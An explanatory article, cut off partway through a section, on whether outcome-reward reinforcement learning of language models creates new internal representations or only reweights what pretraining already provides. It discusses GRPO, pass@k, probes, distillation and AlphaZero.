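# Whether outcome-reward training creates new representations or reweights pretrained ones

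## What is outcome-reward training, and what would count as a new representation?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train it in stages. First the network learns to predict existing text, most of it human writing. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the network attempts problems and its attempts are scored. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In outcome-reward training, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests.

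Outcome-reward training has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about where the gains come from. The rewards may build something in the network that text prediction did not, or they may only make the network use what it already had more often. The question is hard to settle partly because "something new" can mean several things, and evidence about one is often treated as evidence about another.

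### From text prediction to a base model

The network processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The algorithm then works out which small change to each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output) would have lowered the penalty, and makes those changes. It repeats this process on more text.

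The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the text came from web pages and e-books and included a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model was trained on many examples of step-by-step reasoning before it received any reward. Some of the web pages also contained answers that OpenAI's models had generated.

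The base model in an experiment is the model before the outcome-reward training under study. It has usually been trained only on text prediction, but some experiments start from a model that has had further training.

### One step of reward training

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods scored a model's outputs with a second neural network trained on human preferences. RLVR instead uses a program that compares the answer with a known correct one or runs the code against tests. In the simplest version, the program returns 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.

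Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In each training step, the algorithm draws 32 questions, and the current model writes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each one. A rollout may run to tens of thousands of tokens. A program checks each final answer and also gives a reward for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. No part of the score depends on the quality of the reasoning.

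The scores then become advantages. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper that introduced the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group of rollouts for that question and s is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, it gets +3.87 and the fifteen failures get −0.26 each. A rare success therefore pushes harder than a common one. If all sixteen receive the same score, every numerator is zero and the answers to that question give the algorithm nothing to prefer.

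Finally, the algorithm updates the weights so that the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage become more probable in their context, and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a rollout makes a mistake, recovers and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the recovery, at least until other rollouts outweigh this. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits how much credit one update can earn by shifting a probability, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it while keeping the advantage formula. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such update steps.

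### Why distilled models are poor evidence about rewards

Many of the "reasoning models" in the research literature never had outcome-reward training. Their developers instead used distillation, which trains a model to imitate text from a stronger one.

*DeepSeekMath* describes imitation and GRPO in the same terms. Both adjust the probability of tokens in a text, and a coefficient scales each adjustment. In imitation, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model being trained writes the text, and the coefficient depends mainly on the advantage. A distilled model can therefore be trained, token by token, on a line of reasoning that it would never have produced, while a model under GRPO is only scored on its own output.

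Model names can obscure the difference between a model trained by reinforcement learning and one fine-tuned on such a model's outputs. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 alongside smaller models with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Guo and colleagues made these smaller models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning stage. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-weight model, described it as trained by reinforcement learning, and drew a conclusion about what such training fails to change. Their measurements may be sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because no reward acted on that model's weights, only on its teacher's.

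Reward training and distillation also give different results. Guo and colleagues ran more than 10,000 steps of reward training on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which then solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. A distilled Qwen model of the same size solved 72.6%. The two procedures also appear to change the network differently. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in the text to another) take part in solving a problem. They found that distillation causes many additional heads to take part, while GRPO makes only a few targeted changes.

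DeepSeek-R1's training alternated between rewards and rounds of imitation, partly to make its reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner case of reward training because it went straight from text prediction to rewards.

### Activations, features and content

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token. Researchers search the activations for features, which are directions, in effect weighted sums of the numbers, that rise and fall with some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations. A common measure of a probe's success is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores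 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Engineers tend to call an internal encoding a representation if the network can use it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that philosophers also require the encoding to play the right kind of role in the system and to be capable of being wrong. The paper illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog and also when the person sees a horse in bad light. The horse case is a mistake if the state is about dogs, but not if it is about dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light. The correlations are the same on both readings, so they cannot show which one is right.

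A representation's content is what it is about, and that content determines when the representation is correct. A feature is therefore only a candidate for a representation. A good probe shows that a direction correlates with some property, but not whether the direction represents that property or another that happens to accompany it.

### Four things "new" can mean

In an invented example, a base model solves word problems line by line. A signal in its middle layers is high after the line "3 × 12 = 38" and low after "3 × 12 = 36", but the signal doesn't affect what the model writes. After the wrong line, the model continues with 38 and gets the wrong answer. After reward training, it often follows the wrong line with "wait, that should be 36" and finishes correctly. Has training created something new?

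Outcome-reward training could give a model new reach, meaning correct answers that the base model could not get to. Researchers usually check this by sampling the base model many times and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose the base model makes a needed correction in one attempt out of fifty. If a problem needs only one correction, the right answer was already within reach, and training only made it common. If a problem needs ten independent corrections, the base model's chance of making them all is roughly one in a hundred thousand trillion. If training raises the chance of each correction to 90%, the model makes all ten about a third of the time. For practical purposes, the answer is newly within reach, even though the base model could already make each correction.

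Training would have created a new feature if no direction in the base model's activations separated wrong lines from right ones, but some direction in the trained model's activations did. In the invented example, training created no new feature because the base model already had such a direction.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) comes close to testing this. Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes to detect them at 13 points during the reward training of OLMo-2-1B. The model's first-try accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. For the type of mistake they studied most closely, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no trend. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take that high share as proof that the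 model already had the knowledge, but the share did grow slightly while the probes got no better at detecting the mistakes. The growth amounts to about three problems, if the test set held 128 as their procedure suggests, and the model is small and the task narrow.

Bangera and Gupta also have no measurement from before the rewards started, since their earliest is from step 200. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features through other training runs and found that about 86% of their total strengthening happened within the first 50 steps. Bangera and Gupta could therefore have missed a feature that appeared early.

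The invented model uses an old feature in a new way. The signal takes the same values as before, but later layers now respond to it, and this affects the text the model produces. A probe can't detect this change because it reads only the signal, not what the rest of the network does with it. Detecting the change requires altering the signal and seeing whether the output changes.

Yuan and colleagues did roughly that, and their results look like a real counterpart of the signal before training. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, a probe on the activations distinguished attempts that would end in a wrong answer from those that would end in a right one with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence hardly differed between the two, at 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5. When Yuan and colleagues removed the probe's direction while the model was writing, accuracy rose by at most three points, and at the strongest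 setting it fell by six. The information was present, but their tests gave no sign that the model was using it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of small models learning a simple game, reports a change of use after reward training. It found that the training neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts but changed which features dominated the middle of the network. The gains came from heavier reliance on cues in the prompt. The study read activations only at the end of the prompt, so it would have missed anything that formed while the model was writing out its reasoning.

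New content is the strangest of the four, because every number in the network could stay the same. Suppose the signal arose during text prediction because it helped predict that a correction was about to appear. Its content might then be "a correction usually follows here". Reward training then reinforces the use of the signal, because attempts that respond to it pass the check. Its content may now be "this step is wrong". The two readings differ when a mistake is so widespread that nobody ever corrects it in print. The signal stays low, which is accurate on the first reading and an error on the second. Probing the network won't settle which reading is right, and whether a history of rewards can change what a state is about depends on one's theory of content.

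This worry applies to real signals too. Yuan and colleagues describe their signal as awareness of errors, but it reached an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, before any error appeared in the text. The signal reflected more than the problem's difficulty, since in the 3-billion-weight model failed attempts scored higher than successful attempts at the same problem. These results fit a signal that the attempt is going badly at least as well as they fit a signal that a particular step is wrong.

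So the four don't always occur together, and they can separate in more ways than the debate tends to allow. In the invented case, putting an old signal to a new use lets the model solve the ten-correction problem without adding any features. The reverse is also possible. Training might build an error detector in a model that had none, but the detector might only let the model solve on the first attempt what it used to solve by luck on the fiftieth. Sampling the base model would then show that it could already solve the same problems, even though training had created a new feature.

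### How the dispute began

The argument intensified after *DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025. Guo and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only questions and a check on its answers, with no worked examples to imitate. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It wrote longer answers and more often went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives. At one stage of training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The paper presents this as the "emergent development of advanced reasoning patterns", and many readers took it to mean that rewards can teach a language model to reason in ways it could not before, much as game-playing programs had found new strategies through trial and error.

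The paper also contains the opposite reading. Its conclusion says that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and an appendix suggests that the base model has seen so much written reasoning that it can produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. *DeepSeekMath* had gone further a year earlier. It reported that reward training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several attempts but not the chance that at least one attempt was right, and concluded that fundamental capabilities had probably not improved.

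In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base models with their reward-trained versions across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They argued that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that rewards made good reasoning more frequent but often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all. Bangera and Gupta call this account "sharpening" and say that the field has largely settled on it.

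*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right after it. Given up to 64 attempts, the model solved all of them without reward training. But the study also attributes a modest gain in reasoning to longer training, on top of the much larger effect of better formatting.

The two sides also don't always contradict each other. Guo and colleagues describe strategies that appear in the text as training proceeds, while Yue and colleagues make a claim about which problems the model can solve at all. Training could raise the share of attempts in which a model checks its work from one in fifty to most, a striking change in behavior, without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

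## Why might outcome rewards only be able to select?

Both experiments and a theoretical argument support the sharpening account. The model learns only from scores on its own attempts, so it seems that training can make some of those attempts more likely but can't add one that the model would never have written.

### When every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through the case of a question on which all the rollouts fail. Leaving aside refinements, GRPO moves the weights in the direction

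Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where x is the question, yᵢ is a rollout, Aᵢ is its advantage and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in the weights that would most increase the rollout's probability. Equal scores make every advantage zero, so when all the rollouts fail, the whole sum vanishes. The model has spent as much computing on this question as on any other, and the rewards have taught it nothing.

Suppose the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts and the algorithm samples attempts in groups of eight. The chance that all eight fail is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%, so only 0.8% of groups contain a success. On average, the algorithm would have to sample about 125 groups for that question to get one with a success. Groups of 64 would raise the share to 6% but require eight times as many attempts per group.

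Cai and colleagues conclude that a model learns least from rewards on problems just beyond its ability, which are the ones it would have to learn from to solve harder problems than it can now.

The zero arises because GRPO compares attempts only with each other. An algorithm that compared each score with a fixed pass mark would make all eight failures less probable. The probability they lost would shift to other text, but almost all of that text is also wrong, and nothing would direct the probability toward the correct text.

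### The best that reweighting could do

A second argument ignores sampling and asks what perfect training would produce. It assumes that training keeps GRPO's penalty for drift, measured from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, include in their statement of GRPO. For a single question, let q(y) be the probability that the base model writes the text y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training then maximizes

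Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / q(y)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. The number β sets how much the penalty counts.

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one text to another can't improve the total. The gain from a little extra probability, r(y) − β log[π(y)/q(y)] − β, must therefore be the same for every text. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

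where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained probability is the base probability times a factor that depends only on the reward.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work this out for rewards of 1 and 0. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) If the base model solves the question with probability c, the ideal trained model solves it with probability

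c·exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c·exp(1/β))

With β at 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,026. A base success rate of 0.01 then rises to 220.3 / (0.99 + 220.3), or about 0.996. A base success rate of zero stays at zero, however long training lasts. The table lists these ideal results alongside the chance that a real group of eight samples contains anything to learn from.

| Base success rate | Groups of eight with a success | Success rate after ideal reweighting |
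|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.957 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

But the formula describes real training poorly. Under ideal reweighting, the probability of every correct answer to a question rises by the same factor, so the relative odds of two correct solutions don't change. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one success in k attempts then can't fall, for any k. Yet when they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model thousands of attempts per question before and after long reward training, it solved 2,400 questions both times, 163 only before training, and 36 only after. Sampling luck accounts for some of the 163, but the formula doesn't predict such a lopsided loss. If rewards do narrow a model's range, the explanation must lie elsewhere, such as in the small number of attempts used in real training.

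Many RLVR recipes also drop the penalty, and Wu and colleagues treat it as optional. With β at exactly zero, any model that always answers correctly gets the top score, so the formula no longer excludes solutions the base model would never have written. The result of training then depends on where it starts and which successes it happens to sample, so the argument has to rest on the problem of failed groups.

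### Zero and nearly zero

The formula keeps a probability of zero at zero, but a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero. The model's last step, the softmax, exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, and an exponential is always positive. Every token therefore has a positive probability at every point. So does every finite text, which means the base model could in principle write any proof that fits in its context window.

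Wu and colleagues first define a model's support as the set of correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero, but they note that the softmax puts every correct answer in this set. They replace it with what they call empirical support, the correct answers whose probability exceeds some small threshold ε. Answers below the threshold are unlikely to turn up in a realistic number of rollouts, so training is unlikely to reinforce them. This limit, which their title calls a leash, keeps the model close to what the base model can find in practice. How close depends on how many attempts the developers can run.

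Exact support, the set of outputs to which a model gives nonzero probability, doesn't help either side of the dispute. A softmax gives every output a positive probability, so even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has every proof in mathematics in its support. Yet Wu and colleagues doubt that reward training could produce advanced reasoning in GPT-2, and few people would disagree. If a positive probability were enough to make an ability "already there", the claim that rewards only bring out existing abilities would be trivially true of every language model.

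Practical support is hard to measure. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is below 0.00037, or about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. With β at 0.1, the reweighting formula would raise a rate of 0.00037 to about 0.89. So even if a base model never solves a problem in thousands of attempts and its trained version solves it nearly every time, the change could still be pure reweighting. In practice, though, the algorithm would first have to sample a success.

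Sampling settings can also rule out solutions. Wu and colleagues sampled their attempts with a common setting that, at each step, considers only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Any solution that needs a token from the remaining 5% then has zero chance of being sampled, whatever probability the softmax gives it.

### How learning on one problem reaches another

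Both arguments treat each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes the model better at one question usually changes what it writes on others, including questions it has never answered correctly.

In the earlier example, a problem needs ten corrections, and the model makes each one once in fifty attempts. Ideal reweighting on that problem alone would raise the chance of success from about 10⁻¹⁷ to about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the model would still almost never solve it. But suppose the training set also contains problems that need just one correction. In a group of eight attempts, the model solves such a problem at least once about 15% of the time, which gives training some successes to reinforce. If training on these problems raises the chance of making each correction to 90%, and the habit carries over to the harder problem, the model solves that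 problem about a third of the time. Most groups for the harder problem then contain a success, so the model can start to learn from it too.

This can be called selection or creation, depending on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about natural selection.

Wu and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this for the few tasks on which reward training clearly extended the range of problems a model could solve. One task is to color a 20-vertex graph so that no two connected vertices share a color. The base model may handle individual vertices well enough but rarely get all 20 right at once. Another explanation they offer is that the model learned to give its answers in the format the checker accepts. They present both explanations as hypotheses. Other researchers report larger gains on problems that the base model never solved.

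Learning can only spread in this way if the training set contains problems of intermediate difficulty that share steps with the hard ones. Cai and colleagues try to arrange this. They give the model up to 256 attempts at each problem, sort the problems by how soon the model first succeeds, and choose a range for reward training that includes hard problems but also enough that the model sometimes solves. Then they measure again and move the range. But in each round they also train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, so we can't tell from their results what rewards alone would have done.

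Each update changes what the model samples next. Sampling a successful approach more often can lead the model to further successes, but it then samples the alternatives less often, so they get fewer chances to prove useful. In one training run, this second effect outweighed the first. Wu and colleagues followed a small model through 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it with 256 attempts per question. On a set of olympiad problems, the number that only the trained model could solve fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number that only the starting model could solve rose from 22 to 61.

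### Choosing the right text may take a new feature

Even if training only reweighted texts, it might still have to build something inside the network. The formula applies to complete texts, but a model writes one token at a time and has to favor the right continuation before the attempt is finished.

Under the formula, ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of a particular next line by 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)s, up to a constant, where s is the base model's chance of reaching a correct answer after writing that line. If two next lines are equally likely under the base model, and one leads to a correct answer 10% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, the ideal model with β at 0.1 picks the better line 99% of the time.

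To do this on new problems, where no program is checking, the network needs an internal signal that separates promising lines of reasoning from unpromising ones. The base model may already have one. Yuan and colleagues found roughly this kind of signal in a small model that made little use of it. If the base model has no such signal, or only a crude one, training has to create or improve it to come close to the ideal. Training could therefore create features even if it only reweights outputs.

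### What AlphaZero learned without human games

The best evidence that rewards can create features comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns chess by playing against itself. It never sees a human game, so it has no pretrained knowledge of chess for the rewards to select from.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes to read human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network at many points during its training. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to the scores for king safety that the chess program Stockfish uses. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board position. For many concepts, the probes on the network's activations were more accurate, so the network was computing something useful about those concepts. Many of them emerged at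 about the same time early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that human players lack. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that explained its plans, and kept those carrying information found in its own games but not in human ones. Four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in test positions after studying examples of these concepts. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that at least some of the directions captured real chess knowledge.

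McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation. Later work on Leela Chess Zero, an open re-implementation of AlphaZero, provides causal evidence. The version studied has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it takes a single position and gives a probability for each legal move (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that this network represents future moves in chess puzzles (recounted in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). When they altered the activations for the squares involved in those moves, the network's output changed far more than when they altered other squares, so the network uses this information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* adds that learned preferences can override this look-ahead, so even a feature that the network uses doesn't always decide the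 move.

AlphaZero therefore refutes the claim that learning from outcomes can never build representations. It is much weaker evidence that RLVR builds them in language models, because AlphaZero's training almost entirely avoids the problem of failed groups. A network that plays terribly still wins some games, because its opponent plays just as terribly. The opponent also improves as the network does, because McGrath and colleagues refreshed the networks that generated the games after every 1,000 training steps. A language model trained on a fixed set of problems has no opponent matched to its ability, and if it started from random weights, it would produce gibberish and score zero every time.

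AlphaZero also learns from much more than the result of the game. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, and this search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. Training then pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search, and its forecast of the result toward the actual result. The network thus has a target for every position it trains on, and McGrath and colleagues used 4,096 positions in each of a million steps. GRPO, by contrast, has only one score for a whole rollout. AlphaZero's training resembles distillation from a stronger teacher, except that the teacher is the same network aided by search.

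Some researchers are trying to give language models a curriculum more like self-play. Yang and colleagues describe methods in which one model proposes problems, another tries to solve them, and the difficulty changes as the solver improves. In chess, the rules determine who won, but with these methods someone or something still has to check the answers to the new problems.

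## Does the base model already reach the answers if it is sampled often enough?

If outcome-reward training only makes existing solutions more common, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Much of the case for this view, called sharpening, relies on pass@k, which can be hard to interpret.

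### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 selections and 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 64/120, or 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula would give 0.49, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.

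When success rates are averaged over problems, the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts, k, grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. At k = 1, the trained model averages 0.45 and the base model 0.05. The base model moves ahead at 14 attempts. At k = 100, it averages 0.99 and the trained model 0.50, because the base model almost always solves both problems within 100 attempts, while the trained model still solves only one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses a two-problem test set to show how the curves for single problems combine.

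### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues looked for this crossing in three fields. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained with rewards, using six test sets that ranged from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME. In programming, they tested two pairs of models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and one of the pairs on two other sets. In visual reasoning, they compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after reward training on math problems with images. The programming and visual models had gone through instruction tuning or distillation before the reward training, so their "base" versions were not purely pretrained. The largest k was usually 128 for the bigger mathematics sets and 1,024 for AIME and another small competition set.

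The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but in the mathematics tests the base models typically caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9% at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30% ahead on AIME but also fell behind as k increased. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

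Yue and colleagues also found that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a range of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

The right-hand end of such a curve is also the noisiest. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k, so at that point each problem scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. On AIME, a single lucky success in 1,024 attempts at a problem raises the result by 3.3 points.

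Their own controlled training runs gave more mixed results than the headline claim. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a standard 500-problem set. The table shows the percentages for GRPO.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
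| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model had more than doubled its first-try accuracy on both sets and lost almost nothing at k = 256, where it was slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. Yue and colleagues tried five other algorithms, and all of them also finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. So the base model doesn't always score higher when k is large. Training for 300 more steps raised first-try accuracy on Omni-MATH by 3 points but lowered accuracy at k = 256 by more than 4 points.

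The table also shows how far real training is from ideal reweighting, which would turn nearly all of the 69.1% into first-try accuracy. Adding a small KL penalty, the usual way to limit drift from the starting model, left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Ideal reweighting under such a penalty can't lower pass@k at all.

### Would the base model have written the same solutions?

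Solving the same problems doesn't require the same reasoning, so Yue and colleagues also asked how probable the trained model's text was under the base model. They measured its perplexity. For a response of T tokens, this is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where x is the problem and yₜ is token number t. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean less expected text. They took two AIME problems and sampled 16 responses to each from a 7-billion-weight base model and 16 from its trained version. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own responses. To the base model, in other words, they were fairly ordinary text.

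Yue and colleagues conclude that all the reasoning paths of the trained model were already present in the base model. Perplexity measurements on two problems are weak evidence for a claim about all paths, and perplexity is poorly suited to testing it because it averages over tokens. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, so the solution would look ordinary even though the base model would take the step only about once in a million attempts. The measurement makes it unlikely that training taught the model a very different style of reasoning, but it can't rule out a few rare choices that determine whether a solution succeeds.

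Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward-trained version and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the reward-trained model's curve, the distilled model's curve was well above the base model's at every k. They infer that distillation introduces new reasoning patterns and reward training doesn't. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reward training, on a much larger base model. The comparison therefore shows that reward training didn't produce these patterns in a small model, but not where DeepSeek-R1's patterns came from.

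Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found that distillation doesn't always widen the range of questions a model can answer either. When the teacher's text supplied reasoning patterns but no new knowledge, the student improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest, much as models do under reward training. The conference version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, presents the role of new knowledge as a conjecture. Kim and colleagues also report that reward training led their small models to produce good responses that were absent from the models' output before training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every reasoning path was already in the base model.

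### From sometimes right to already able

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a model that fails once but succeeds within k tries as having a "latent ability", and treats pass@k as a direct test of whether the model's output contains a correct line of reasoning. Pass@k tests this only if correct answers come from correct reasoning.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a pass@1000 of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems, it would be expected to answer about 19 correctly at least once without doing any mathematics. That is the same number as the trained 7-billion-weight model and four fewer than its base. Language models write out a solution, and their wrong answers cluster around plausible values, so they may be more or less likely than the random program to reach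 a correct answer by luck.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested a model on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved all of them before any reward training. Instead of pass@k, they propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 1, all values of τ count equally. At k = 1,024, half of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.07%, so pass@k depends mostly on whether a model ever solves a problem and hardly at all on how often.

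The ranking changes when a model has to solve a problem with some reliability to get credit for it. On a version of the probability problems that differed from the training problems, the base model led when τ was below 0.01 but had lost much of its coverage by τ = 0.025. Across five kinds of problem, the base model solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the GRPO-trained model. Sharpening also makes success more reliable, so both accounts predict that the trained model will win when τ is high, and its lead doesn't show that rewards created an ability. Cover@τ removes most of the luck from the comparison but doesn't settle the dispute.

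Other researchers keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts because more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the right answer by luck. But a small k also misses the rare successes that the sharpening account is about. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), however, reports that after enough attempts, further sampling rarely solves another problem, so the models are evidently not guessing at random on the problems that remain.

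Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck. A program can hardly pass a full set of tests by accident, and their programming results matched those in mathematics. They also removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answers without any reasoning, and the curves kept their shape. Then they checked the correct solutions to the hardest remaining problems by hand. The base model had solved seven of these problems. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one correct line of reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was four out of six.

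One of the solutions they print as correct shows how hard this judgment is. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed starts, the model sets up the right equation but adds the four group sizes to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether this counts as an ability the base model already had depends on how strict the reader is, and a strict enough reader would lower the base model's score.

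### Requiring sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. The estimator stays the same, except that c now counts only these successes.

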